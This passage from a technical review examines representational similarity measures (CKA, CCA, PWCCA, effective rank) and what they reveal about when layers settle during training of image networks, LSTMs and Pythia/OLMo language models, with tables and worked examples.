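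A chart that compares layers within one checkpoint can stop changing even while the layers all change together. A dip in CKA between checkpoints may come from a few dozen blue or white images. Such a dip reflects a real change in the network, but it is not evidence that the network represents the other images differently.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

Debiasing does not solve this problem. Nguyen and colleagues used the unbiased estimator of HSIC and still found the blocks. The correction removes only each input's product with itself, so the large products between different dominant inputs remain. With 100 dominant inputs, there are 4,950 such pairs.

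Removing the dominant inputs works better, as the vanishing blocks show, but it is awkward over a whole training run. The dominant images change during training, so a list made from the final checkpoint would miss images that dominated earlier ones. Making a new list for each checkpoint would change the reference inputs from one comparison to the next. The safest course is to remove every input that dominates at any checkpoint and report the score both with and without them. The scores without them describe only part of the representation, because the network did learn to respond strongly to blue backgrounds.

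Another option is to use a different kernel. Davari and colleagues found that RBF CKA with a narrow bandwidth, 0.2 times the median distance between inputs, did not change when they shifted one of two artificial clusters, because it compares only close neighbours, which had moved together. CKA with a linear or wider RBF kernel fell below 0.2. But in the layer-matching test on image networks, the narrow kernel was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 99.3% for linear CKA. It also needs more data. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared pairs of image models on between 1,000 and 40,000 images, and found that most versions of CKA had settled by 10,000 but the narrow kernel needed 30,000. Nguyen and colleagues found that every kernel they tried was sensitive to dominant inputs, though the linear one gave the strongest blocks.

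Davari and colleagues advise using several measures side by side. This helps most when the measures are known to weight directions differently, because a disagreement between them then gives some information about where the change took place. Suppose one direction holds 96% of the variance in a 64-unit layer, the other 63 share the rest equally, and only the dominant direction is replaced between two checkpoints. If each unit carries one direction, the scores are as follows.

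| Measure | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.00003 |
| Procrustes, normalised | 0.04 |
| PWCCA | 0.62 |
| Mean CCA | 0.98 |

Someone who saw only the CKA score would conclude that the layer had changed completely, while someone who saw only mean CCA would conclude that it had hardly changed. Together, the two scores point to a change in a few strong directions, and checking the activations with the largest norms would show whether a handful of inputs caused it. Agreement among the measures is less informative, because all three can fail together, as they did in the last rows of Ding and colleagues' results.

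### Twenty-four measures on the same tests

Most of these tests compared a handful of measures, and often the same people had designed both the test and the measure that did best. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 measures on six tests, using 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another).

Two of the tests use ten models that differ only in their seed, and check whether models with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy or in their individual predictions. Three others use groups of five models trained under different conditions: with some of the labels randomised, with a planted cue that reveals the label, or with different amounts of augmentation (altered copies of the training data). Models from the same group should be more similar to each other than to models from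 other groups. The last test checks whether layers of one network are less similar the further apart they are.

All of these models had finished training, and every test except the last compares only the final hidden layer. None of the tests follows a layer across checkpoints, and the 24 measures do not include effective rank or related quantities. ReSi therefore helps researchers choose a similarity measure for a given kind of network, but it cannot show how well that measure identifies when a layer stabilizes.

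The table shows results for two of the networks. The number before the slash is for BERT on film reviews, and the number after it is for ResNet-18, an image classifier, on 100 classes of photographs. For the three tests with groups, the number is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every pair from the same group scores higher than every pair from different groups. The other rows give rank correlations, with the sign chosen so that 1 is the best result. For each input, Jaccard similarity is the number of nearest neighbours that appear in both representations' lists divided by the number that appear in either.

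| Test | PWCCA | SVCCA | Procrustes | Linear CKA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.33 / −0.02 | −0.08 / 0.29 | −0.14 / 0.21 | −0.06 / 0.36 | 0.17 / −0.11 |
| Difference in predictions | −0.32 / 0.13 | 0.47 / 0.21 | 0.40 / 0.24 | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.54 / 0.36 |
| Randomised labels | 0.27 / 0.81 | 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.35 / 1.00 |
| Planted cue | 0.32 / 0.99 | 0.36 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.64 / 1.00 |
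| Augmentation | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.61 / 0.40 | 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.39 / 0.79 |
| Order of layers | 1.00 / 0.11 | 0.64 / 0.20 | 0.99 / 0.55 | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.96 / 0.55 |

No measure did best on every type of model. Over all the tests, linear CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which few people use for this purpose, did best on images. The result can also depend on how the data is prepared. Klabunde and colleagues tested Procrustes distance with and without scaling each activation matrix to the same overall size. On BERT models with randomised labels, it scored 0.86 without scaling and 0.49 with it, which suggests that the overall size of the activations carried information about the labels.

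The row for the planted cue matters most to anyone who wants to know what a network has learned. CKA perfectly separated the ResNet-18 models by how far they could rely on the cue during training, but it separated the BERT models poorly, scoring 0.38, so a measure that works on one kind of network may not work on another. Even a perfect score shows only that the groups differ, and someone who did not already know about the cue could not identify it from the score.

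Several older findings hold up. PWCCA again put the layers of a Transformer in order but not those of an image network, as in Kornblith and colleagues' matching test. Procrustes distance was rarely the best measure but always ranked in the better half, which fits the consistency that Ding and colleagues reported. The CCA family as a whole did worse than measures that align representations or compare pairs of inputs. The claim that CKA is simply the better measure has held up worst, because its lead depends on the kind of network and on the question. The link between similarity and accuracy among models that differ only in their seeds was still weak when 24 measures were tested instead of three. For BERT on film reviews, the best measure reached a correlation of 0.35, and for ResNet-18 the best was CKA, with 0.36.

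## What the measures show in image and recurrent networks

The best-known finding from tracking representations is that a network's layers settle in order, starting with those nearest the input. Raghu and colleagues reported this bottom-up convergence in 2017, after using SVCCA to follow two image classifiers as they trained on CIFAR-10. One was a convolutional network with four convolutional layers and two fully connected layers before the output, and the other was a residual network with a shortcut connection around each of its 30 blocks of layers. At several points in training, they compared every layer with every layer of the fully trained network.

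### Layers that settle from the bottom up

The result is a series of square charts, one for each moment in training. Each cell shows how similar one layer at that moment is to one layer of the finished network, so the diagonal compares each layer with its own final form. The diagonal values approach 1 as training proceeds, and in a network that settles bottom-up, the layers nearest the input get close to 1 first.

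Cells off the diagonal need a baseline, because neighbouring layers of a finished network are often similar. If the final versions of layers 4 and 5 have a similarity of 0.8, then a similarity of 0.8 between an early version of layer 5 and the final layer 4 means little. The residual network's charts had stripes because its shortcut connections copy earlier activations into later layers, which also makes layers similar to one another.

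The very top layers did not follow the bottom-up order, possibly because the labels constrain the output directly. A ten-class network produces only ten numbers per image, and once most of its answers are right, those numbers resemble their final values even if the layers below are still changing.

Recurrent networks process text one word at a time and carry a hidden state from each word to the next. Their layers settle in a similar order. Raghu and colleagues found this order in a stacked LSTM (long short-term memory network, a common recurrent design) trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA and found it in shallow LSTMs trained on the Penn Treebank and on WikiText-2, a larger collection, and in a deeper LSTM trained on WikiText-2.

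Morcos and colleagues repeated the comparison with cosine and Euclidean distance, which count a rotation of the activations as a change. The same order appeared, though with much more noise, so it does not depend on PWCCA's invariance to rotation. In the deeper LSTM, however, the result changed noticeably when they took a plain mean of the canonical correlations instead of a weighted one. They see this as an argument for weighting, but it could also mean that the order in that network holds mainly for the strong directions.

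Reference inputs must be chosen with extra care for a recurrent network, because its hidden state depends on all the input so far. Morcos and colleagues compared the hidden states at 20 successive positions in a text and, even with CCA, found little similarity to the state at the last position until late in the sequence. Two checkpoints are therefore comparable only at the same positions in the same text.

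### Could the order be an artefact?

Some layers start closer to their final state than others. In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) compared early checkpoints of four convolutional designs with fully trained networks and found that the earliest layers hardly changed during training. They attribute this to these layers computing nearly linear functions of the image even before training.

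Suppose an early layer's similarity to its final form is 0.8 before training and 0.9 halfway through, while a late layer's goes from 0.2 to 0.6. Both layers have closed half of their initial gap to 1, although the early layer looks much closer to settling. Dividing each layer's gain by its initial gap corrects for the different starting points, but requires a checkpoint of the untrained network.

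Changes also accumulate with depth, because every layer receives its input from the layers before it. Partway through training, each layer of a ten-layer network might pass on what it receives but add a deviation from its final behaviour worth 2% of its output's variance. If the deviations are independent, the first layer shares 98% of its variance with its final form, and the tenth shares only 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. The chart would show bottom-up convergence even though every layer's own weights were equally close to their final state. One could separate the two effects by feeding each layer the activations it receives in the finished network and checking whether it already responds as it will at the end of training.

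Differences in width are less likely to explain the order within one run. The convolutional networks of Morcos and colleagues have 64 channels in the first layer and 512 in the last. With 10,000 images and one averaged value per channel, the expected mean squared canonical correlation between two unrelated layers is 0.006 if each has 64 channels and 0.051 if each has 512. Chance therefore raises the correlation slightly more for late layers. Counting every image position as a separate column would reverse this, but Raghu and colleagues treat positions as rows when they compare a layer with itself.

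The learning rate also affects when a layer appears to settle. *Subspace Clustering Based Analysis of Neural Networks* (2021) describes each layer by linking every input to a few others with related activations. It then uses CKA to compare the links at each epoch (pass through the data) with those after the last epoch. Shallow layers again reached their final state much earlier than deeper ones. But the similarity jumped when the learning rate dropped, every 30 epochs, especially in the deeper layers. A plateau before a drop therefore shows only that the layer has settled for the current learning rate.

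*How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) avoids this complication. It trains networks such as ResNet-18 for 4,000 epochs, mostly at a constant learning rate, and uses CKA to compare each layer with itself at many pairs of epochs. A period in which a layer barely changes appears as a bright square on the resulting chart, whether or not the layer resembles its final state.

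### Why shallow layers might settle first

Chen, Yuille and Zhou (2023), in *Which Layer Is Learning Faster?*, also found that shallow layers tend to converge faster, and attribute this to the shape of the loss. Shallow layers reach flatter minima, where the loss changes little when the weights move. Their gradients are therefore more stable and predict later gradients better, which allows faster training. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) lists two other possibilities, that shallow layers stay closer to their starting weights or that their gradients vanish as the loss shrinks. In either case, a layer could stop changing early without having learned faster.

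Chen and colleagues also report that shallow layers tend to learn the low-frequency components of the target function, which vary slowly as the input changes, while deep layers learn the high-frequency ones. This would fit the bottom-up order, since networks generally learn low frequencies first. Two other results suggest the reverse. *Understanding Layer-wise Contributions in Deep Neural Networks through Spectral Analysis* (2021) predicts that training only the initial layers favours high frequencies more than training only the later ones does. Xu and Zhou, in *Deep Frequency Principle Towards Understanding Why Deeper Learning Is Faster*, found that the function left for the rest of the network to learn shifts towards lower frequencies at deeper hidden layers.

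These papers define a layer's contribution differently, so their results may be compatible. But the frequency explanation is much less well established than the order it is meant to explain.

The layers may also learn together at first. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) measured CKA between groups of layers at each stage of training. The fourth group was very similar to the fifth, sixth and seventh in the first few epochs, but the similarity then fell to a low level. The paper suggests that all the groups initially learn to respond to particular classes, with later layers relying on crude class features from earlier ones.

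High CKA is consistent with this account, but any other strong pattern shared by the layers would also produce it. *What Do Lorentz-Equivariant Jet Taggers Learn?* (2026), a study of networks that classify sprays of particles from collisions, makes the same point about its own CKA charts, which show where layers become similar or reorganise but not which physical quantities they encode. To identify those quantities, the study uses linear probes and ablation (disabling parts of the network).

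### Directions that settle and directions that do not

Different directions in a layer settle at different times. Morcos and colleagues found that many canonical correlations were still changing after performance had levelled off, both in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and in LSTMs trained on the two text collections.

They then examined whether directions that settle early stay settled:

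1. They compared a layer at an early checkpoint with the same layer halfway through training.
2. They selected the 100 directions that matched best and the 100 that matched worst.
3. They compared both sets with the layer at other points in training.

The best-matched directions remained in the layer throughout, while the worst-matched ones quickly disappeared from it. Morcos and colleagues selected the directions using the halfway checkpoint, so the result there is not evidence. The selection also explains a sudden spike at that checkpoint in the curve for the worst-matched set. The evidence comes from the later checkpoints, which played no part in the selection and where the difference between the sets persisted.

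The test does not establish Morcos and colleagues' suggestion that the directions still changing after performance levels off are noise. It tracks patterns that the layer had early in training and then lost, and a pattern can disappear because it was noise or because a better feature replaced it. The changing directions also include patterns that the layer has yet to acquire, which the test did not track.

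The changes are also more than a reassignment of roles among units, because CCA ignores such reassignment. A low canonical correlation means that the layer at one checkpoint contains a pattern over the inputs that no weighted sum of its units at the other checkpoint can closely reproduce. Some of these patterns may be useful but weak, like the late-growing second mode of the linear network.

An experiment by Raghu and colleagues gives the noise hypothesis some support. They compared two convolutional networks trained from different random weights and ranked the directions in each layer by how well they matched between the networks. When they kept only the 25 best-matched directions of a 512-unit fully connected layer, with no retraining, the network classified CIFAR-10 images almost as accurately as with all 512. When they instead kept randomly chosen units, or the most active ones, they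 needed far more of them to reach the same accuracy.

However, Raghu and colleagues chose these directions because two fully trained networks shared them, not because the directions had settled early. CIFAR-10 also has only ten classes, and a fully collapsed layer needs nine directions to separate them. A language model has to distinguish many more possibilities, and when Ding and colleagues deleted the weak directions of a BERT layer, their probes lost accuracy.

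One could test the hypothesis directly by deleting the directions that are still changing after performance levels off. The test would also need to measure the effect on rare inputs, since a feature that matters for only a few inputs hardly affects average performance.

### Networks that generalise and networks that memorise

Similarity measures can also reveal differences between training runs that reach the same loss. Morcos and colleagues trained two groups of five convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one with the true labels and the other with a fixed random shuffling of them, which it could only memorise. Both groups reached nearly zero training loss.

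In the early layers, PWCCA similarity between networks was about the same for the generalising group as for the memorising group. In the later layers, the generalising networks were much more similar to one another than the memorising networks were. Two memorising networks were no more alike than a memorising and a generalising one, even though both memorising networks had learned the same shuffled labels.

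The outputs, by contrast, were nearly identical for networks in the same group on the training images, because they had all fitted the same labels. On test images, only the generalising networks agreed. The difference between the groups is therefore visible at the output only when the reference inputs are test images.

The result also depended on the measure. Cosine and Euclidean distance did not reveal the difference in the later layers. Plain CCA and SVCCA showed the broad pattern, but plain CCA did not show that the generalising networks became more similar again in the last two layers.

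These results show that hidden layers can differ systematically when the training loss does not. They do not provide a test for memorisation in a single run, because the evidence is the agreement among several networks. The pattern may also depend on the kind of network, since in later tests by Klabunde and colleagues, PWCCA grouped ResNet-18 models by their share of random labels much better than it grouped BERT models.

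Morcos and colleagues also found that wider networks converged to more similar representations. Across their pairs of networks, the correlation between PWCCA distance and test accuracy was −0.96, and they suggest the distance might predict test accuracy without held-out data. But the networks differed in width, and greater width could have caused both the higher accuracy and the greater similarity. Among networks that differ only in their seeds, similarity and accuracy are weakly related.

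Width had little effect on similarity before training. From the narrowest to the widest networks, the distance fell only from about 0.67 to 0.63 before training, compared with a fall from 0.47 to 0.28 after it. Using CKA, Kornblith and colleagues found that wider trained networks are more similar. They also found that early layers approach a similarity of 1 at smaller widths than later layers do, so a score of 0.9 is less remarkable for an early layer than for a late one.

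Another experiment compared 200 networks with the same design but different starting weights and learning rates. They reached similar training losses, and many had similar test accuracy, but their PWCCA distances divided them into five clusters that matched the learning rates. The clusters also matched groups from earlier work that measured how well each network withstood the removal of its filters. This agreement is good evidence that the clusters reflect a difference in how the networks work, though the distances do not show what that difference is.

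### When separate networks become alike

Most such comparisons use fully trained networks, but Kapoor and colleagues followed pairs of networks during training. The networks were ResNet and VGG image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and those in each pair differed only in their random seeds. At each epoch, the researchers rotated one network's activations to fit the other's and measured the correlation between the two. They fitted and tested the rotation on different images so that a chance fit would not inflate the score.

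Most of the similarity arose within the first epoch, well before accuracy peaked. Comparing early checkpoints with fully trained networks gave the same result, as did testing vision transformers and networks that learned from images without labels. In the earliest layers of the convolutional networks, training changed the similarity little and sometimes reduced it.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that most of this convergence comes from shared inputs and network design rather than the final solution to the task. The networks trained without labels support that view. The timing alone is weaker evidence, because a network can learn a lot in one epoch. With the batch size of 32 used for vision transformers, one epoch on ImageNet takes about 40,000 updates, and in supervised training the labels influence all of them. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know when in the first epoch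 the similarity arises.

The memorising networks also complicate this conclusion. Their later layers ended up less alike than those of the generalising networks, which had the same design and were trained on the same images, so the labels must have had some effect. Both results could hold if networks with shuffled labels first become alike and then diverge as they memorise. Tracking their similarity from the first updates onwards would show whether this happens.

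Two networks may also still be changing while the score comparing them stays flat, if both change in the same way or in directions too weak to affect the score. Kapoor and colleagues give a related warning that the early plateau could reflect a limitation of their measures.

Similarity also depends on the reference inputs. Kapoor and colleagues tested ImageNet networks on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and pictures with added noise. The early layers were about as similar as on ordinary images, but the later layers diverged. Their similarity was lower on the image sets where accuracy was lower.

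### Which layers change when a network forgets

A network that learns a second task often loses much of its accuracy on the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, used CKA to find which layers change during forgetting. They trained image networks on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. The two tasks had separate output layers and shared all the layers below.

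CKA between the network before and after the second task stayed high in the lower layers and fell considerably in the higher ones. The pattern held for three types of network, and also in a second experiment that kept the categories the same but changed the kinds of image within them. For example, a network might have to recognise the same broad group of animals from images of different species.

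The CKA scores show where the representation changed but not whether that change caused the forgetting, so Ramasesh and colleagues also intervened in the network. When they froze the lowest layers during the second task, the network learned that task almost as well as when all layers were trained. In another test, they trained the network on the second task and then reset some layers to their weights from before that training. Resetting the highest layers restored much of the accuracy on the first task, far more than resetting the same number of the lowest layers.

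They then examined two common remedies for forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights from the values they had at the end of the first task, and a replay buffer mixes some of the old training examples into the new ones. Both reduced forgetting, and the higher layers changed less as the remedy was made stronger.

However, large changes in the higher layers do not always cause forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues give an example based on weight orthogonalisation, another remedy, in which the higher layers can change by any amount without the network forgetting the first task.

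Their mathematical model shows that the reverse is possible too. It freezes every hidden layer after the first task and trains only the final weights. Let g(x) be the vector of hidden activations for input x. With a learning rate η and a loss L, one training step on the second task changes the output f(x) for an image from the first task by

Δf(x) = −η Σₓ′ (g(x)·g(x′)) ∂L/∂f(x′),

where the sum runs over the training images x′ of the second task. If the old image's activations are perpendicular to those of all the new images, its output does not change. If they overlap, it usually does, and the network can forget the first task. Since the hidden layers are frozen, CKA between each of them before and after the second task is exactly 1, however much the network forgets.

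## What the measures show in language models

A language model learns grammar, word meaning and topic by learning to predict the next word, without labels for any of them. In *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2018) tried to determine when each kind of information appears during training.

### Comparing a language model with taggers

The language model was a two-layer LSTM, trained on 227 million tokens of Wikipedia text and measured after each of 50 passes through the data. Separate small LSTMs, called taggers, were each trained to predict one property of the next word: its part of speech, its semantic category, or the Wikipedia article it comes from, which stands for its topic. The language model and a trained tagger were then run on the same test text, and SVCCA was computed between their matching layers. The reasoning was that a language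 model that represents parts of speech should resemble a network that learned only to predict them.

SVCCA scores between different networks are hard to interpret without a ceiling and a floor for comparison. Saphra and Lopez set the ceiling by comparing two language models that differed only in their starting weights, and the similarity never rose much above 0.64. They set the floor by comparing a language model with taggers trained on shuffled labels. Those scores were above zero, probably because the taggers read the same sentences as the language model.

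In the recurrent layers, the part-of-speech tagger was the most similar to the language model from early in training. The semantic taggers were less similar, and the topic tagger was the least similar and took the longest to stabilise. The topic tagger's similarity rose during training but stayed below the baseline from shuffled topics. Without that baseline, this rise would have looked like clear evidence that the model was coming to represent topic as the tagger did.

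The ranking of the categories is less certain than the slow rise for topic. The taggers predicted the next word's part of speech with only 50% accuracy and its topic with 36%. When Saphra and Lopez used taggers that label the current word instead, part-of-speech accuracy rose to 93%, but that tagger's similarity to the language model fell sharply. A tagger with finer grammatical categories then ranked highest in similarity. The similarity curves kept similar shapes.

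Saphra and Lopez also trained classifiers directly on the language model's activations. The classifiers' accuracy hardly changed as the model trained, although the loss and the activations did, and Saphra and Lopez conclude that such classifiers are ineffective for studying learning dynamics. But accuracy may have been stable because parts of speech were readable from the first measurement onwards, while the rest of the representation changed. Unlike a classifier, which tests whether the information is present, SVCCA tests whether the layer resembles one built for that information.

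In Saphra and Lopez's model, the first recurrent layer reached its final state slightly after the second, whereas the layers of the deeper LSTM that Raghu and colleagues had studied settled from the bottom up. Saphra and Lopez suggest that their much larger training set explains the difference, because their model had already trained on a great deal of text by the first measurement.

### How small and large models settle

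Later work mostly uses Transformers with public checkpoints. Pythia, a suite of models from the research group EleutherAI, is convenient because all its models were trained on the same text in the same order. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) used linear CKA to compare earlier checkpoints of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with each model's final checkpoint.

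Each layer of a Transformer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP part, which processes each position separately. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. Diehl Martinez and colleagues measured these outputs, not the stream itself.

After 20% of training, the average CKA was 0.8 for the MLP parts and 0.7 for the attention parts of the largest model, and around 0.5 in the two smallest models. Early layers settled first at every size, and the large models had higher averages because more of their later layers had settled too.

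Diehl Martinez and colleagues describe nearly all layers of the larger models as stable by this point. Scores of 0.7 and 0.8 are weak evidence of stability, because the untrained layer in the worked linear network already had a CKA of 0.774 with its final state. The comparison between model sizes is more informative than the timing, but the models also differed in peak learning rate, which was 0.001 for the smallest and 0.00016 for the largest. Larger steps could keep a small model's activations changing for longer, regardless of its capacity.

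The paper also links settling to the effective rank of the weights. Among the attention parts, layers that reached a CKA of 0.45 within the first 10% of training tended to have weight matrices that kept a high effective rank. The correlation was 1.00 in the smallest model and 0.73 in the largest, but the smallest has only six layers. For the MLP parts, the correlation was 0.63 in the smallest model and 0.11 in the largest. Diehl Martinez and colleagues call the link purely correlational.

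A comparison of model outputs supports the same conclusion about size. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much next-token predictions differed between models trained with different seeds. After an initial phase of near-uniform predictions, the models converged sharply, diverged sharply, and then, except for the smaller ones, slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster. Because this result is based on predictions, it does not depend on how CKA weights the directions of a layer.

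When representations settle, however, depends a lot on the measure. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compared Pythia with Mamba, a language model of a different design. It compared each token's ten nearest neighbours in the two models, and computed CKA after rescaling each model's activations to equal variance in every direction. On both measures, Pythia matched Mamba after 5,000 of its 143,000 training steps, or about 4%. The overall distribution of Pythia's variance across directions took much longer to stabilise. Which tokens lie close together seems to be fixed early, while the relative strengths of the directions keep changing.

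### Collapse, expansion and compression

Li and colleagues made the most detailed study of those strengths. They followed Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and two OLMo-2 models from the research institute AI2, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. For each checkpoint, they computed effective rank and the spectral exponent α from the covariance of the last layer's activations at the last token of each of 15,000 web texts. The two measures usually move in opposite directions.

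The loss fell almost steadily, but effective rank did not. It went through three phases:

1. A fast collapse, while the learning rate was still ramping up. Li and colleagues call this the warmup phase. At step 1,000, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model produced repetitive text that had little to do with its prompt.
2. An expansion to between two and three times as many effective directions, which they call entropy-seeking.
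3. A compression, in which variance gathered again in the strongest directions.

Later training is less regular than the phase names suggest. The larger OLMo-2 model went through further expansion and compression late in training, and Li and colleagues expect that longer runs could add more phases like these.

They then looked for changes in behaviour at the same times. To measure memorisation, they compared Pythia with a reference model that predicts each token by finding the longest run of preceding tokens that also appears in the training data and counting what came next there. They correlated the probabilities that the two models gave to the answers to factual questions from TriviaQA. In 89% of cases the matching run was five tokens or shorter, so the measure mainly captures how closely Pythia follows short phrases in its training data.

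This correlation rose during the expansion and peaked near its end, then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved throughout the expansion and the compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed low for a long time and then rose quickly, mostly during the compression.

Li and colleagues interpret this as a move from short phrases to longer context. The memorisation measure directly supports the claim about short phrases, but the evidence for longer context comes from TriviaQA, and a model needs stored facts to answer trivia questions without supporting text. The late rise could therefore show that the model had learned enough facts, or had learned to retrieve them, without any change in how much context it used.

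Even the sign of the correlation between effective rank and accuracy depends on which checkpoints one includes. Across all the checkpoints of each model, effective rank and SciQ accuracy had a correlation between −0.62 and −0.89. But accuracy also rose during the expansion, when rank was rising, so the negative correlations reflect the later checkpoints. Anything else that changed steadily over that period would also correlate with accuracy, including the learning rate, which decayed in both model families. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

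Correlations across separate training runs partly avoid this problem, and they are weaker. In an experiment with 108 models, Kulkarni and colleagues found that the geometry of the final activations did not reliably predict performance.

### A toy model of the phases

Li and colleagues also offer an explanation, based on their analysis of a small linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. In their setup, some classes are much more common than others, and the features have fewer dimensions than there are classes. Both conditions hold in language models, since some tokens are far more frequent than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the width of a layer.

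Let F be the matrix of features, with one row per example, and W the output weights. Let A hold the errors, meaning the predicted probability of each class, minus 1 for the correct class. With a learning rate η, gradient descent gives

dF/dt = −ηAWᵀ

dW/dt = −ηFᵀA.

If FᵀF equals WWᵀ at the start, it remains equal, and the two matrices share their singular values and the directions that connect them. The growth of each singular value σ is then proportional to its own size:

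dσ/dt = −η(uᵀAv)σ,

where u is the direction's pattern over the examples and v its pattern over the classes. The term uᵀAv measures how well these patterns line up with the remaining errors. A strong direction therefore grows faster than a weak one that lines up with the errors equally well, much as in the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues. Common classes contribute more examples to the errors, so the network learns them first.

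In simulations, the common classes separated first, and then the features and weights expanded, which raised the effective rank. When the rare classes began to separate, no free dimension was left, so the network encoded them mostly in the direction that was already strongest, and the effective rank fell.

The controls are the strongest evidence for this argument. When the classes were equally common, the compression disappeared and rank kept rising. The compression also disappeared with three dimensions for four classes, which is enough to place all four at equal angles from one another, and when squared error replaced cross-entropy.

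The toy model explains the compression better than the collapse. Rank can fall and recover without any of these special conditions, as it did in the worked linear network with squared error and a constant learning rate. The simulations show that skewed frequencies and too few dimensions are enough to produce the compression in a linear model, under assumptions that Li and colleagues call unrealistic, such as that learning one example never changes the features of another. They did not vary either condition in a Transformer. One could do so by training language models that differ only in vocabulary size or the width of the last layer, and checking whether the compression appears when the theory predicts it.

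### Do other measurements find the same phases?

Several papers from 2026 give mixed evidence on this pattern. Song, Li and colleagues (2026) report the closest agreement in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*. They studied 19 checkpoints of the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, using the participation ratio to measure how tokens vary within one document, whereas the study of last tokens measured how different texts vary. The participation ratio also fell early in training and then rose. This shows that the early fall and recovery do not depend on the last token or on one formula for rank, but the phases were already known in this training suite.

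Song and colleagues also tracked how a document's tokens change from layer to layer. Between steps 256 and 512, less than 0.4% of the way through training, the deep layers moved abruptly into the region where fully trained models lie. Measurements starting at step 1,000 would have missed this change.

The collapse seems to depend on the model's starting weights. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) trained models on time series (sequences of measurements) rather than text. A model with random starting weights collapsed and then expanded. A model already trained on language apparently skipped the collapse, and its middle layers gained rank while its early and late layers lost it. An initial collapse may therefore indicate that a network is organising random activations, whatever data it learns from.

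*NITP* (2026), which proposes a different training objective, instead reports that ordinary next-token training produces a "rapid and monotonic collapse" of effective rank in the last layer, with no later expansion. It uses the same formula as Li and colleagues but computes it over every token in a small batch of training data. This mixes variation within texts with variation between them, and the spectrum can differ from batch to batch. Since Song and colleagues found a recovery within documents, the choice of tokens alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Differences in the models and the length of training may also contribute.

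*Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) followed two newer models, using seven checkpoints of OLMo 3 (7 billion parameters) and eleven of Apertus (8 billion). Effective rank, expressed as a fraction, rose slightly in OLMo 3, from 0.669 to 0.694 in one group of layers, and stayed between about 0.64 and 0.67 in Apertus. With so few checkpoints, an early collapse would be easy to miss. But neither model ended with the clear drop in rank that a long compression would produce.

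*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) also describes expansion followed by slow compression, but it measures how much information about the input a representation keeps beyond what it needs for prediction. It reports that models with fewer than 7 billion parameters struggle to compress late in training, whereas Li and colleagues found compression by their own measure in models as small as 160 million parameters. The two kinds of compression occur at roughly the same stage of training, but a model can evidently show one without much of the other.

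The early collapse and the expansion after it are therefore fairly well supported for models that start from random weights. The late compression is well documented in Pythia and OLMo-2 but less certain in other models. Li and colleagues could study only models with public checkpoints, up to 12 billion parameters, so they could not test whether the largest commercial models go through the same phases.

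### Removing the strongest directions

During a phase when variance gathers in the strongest directions, those directions might hold what the model has learned. Li and colleagues tested this by deleting principal directions from the representations of fully trained models and measuring accuracy on SciQ, where each question has four options and guessing gives an accuracy of 0.25.

| Model | Intact | Without the 10 strongest | Without the 50 strongest | Only the 10 strongest | Only the 50 strongest |
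|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.835 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.866 | 0.855 | 0.859 | 0.232 | 0.324 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.906 | 0.202 | 0.327 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.970 | 0.155 | 0.308 |

Pythia-1B scored slightly higher without its ten strongest directions than with them. With only those ten, it scored no better than chance, and with only the fifty strongest, it scored just a few points above chance.

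This is a problem for any measure that weights directions by their variance. Suppose a layer has 2,048 directions, and the variance along the j-th is proportional to 1/j. We can compare the original layer with two damaged copies, one that keeps only the ten highest-variance directions and one that loses only those ten. To calculate the scores below, we set the correlation to zero for each deleted direction and assume that each unit carries one direction.

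| Measure | Only the 10 strongest | Without the 10 strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| Procrustes, normalised | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| PWCCA | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Mean CCA | 0.005 | 0.995 |

Linear CKA gives the higher score to the copy that, in the real models, could no longer answer the questions. So a CKA curve that has levelled off near 1 may reflect directions that matter little for answering SciQ questions. Mean CCA ranks the two copies correctly here only because it counts every direction equally, which also means noise can dominate its score.

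Effective rank has a similar weakness. Computed from the variances, it is about 281 for the original layer and about 774 for the copy without its ten strongest directions. Deleting those directions made almost no difference to accuracy, but it increased effective rank by a factor of 2.75, as much as the whole expansion phase. Some of the expansion and compression in real models could likewise come from a few strong directions growing or shrinking relative to the rest.

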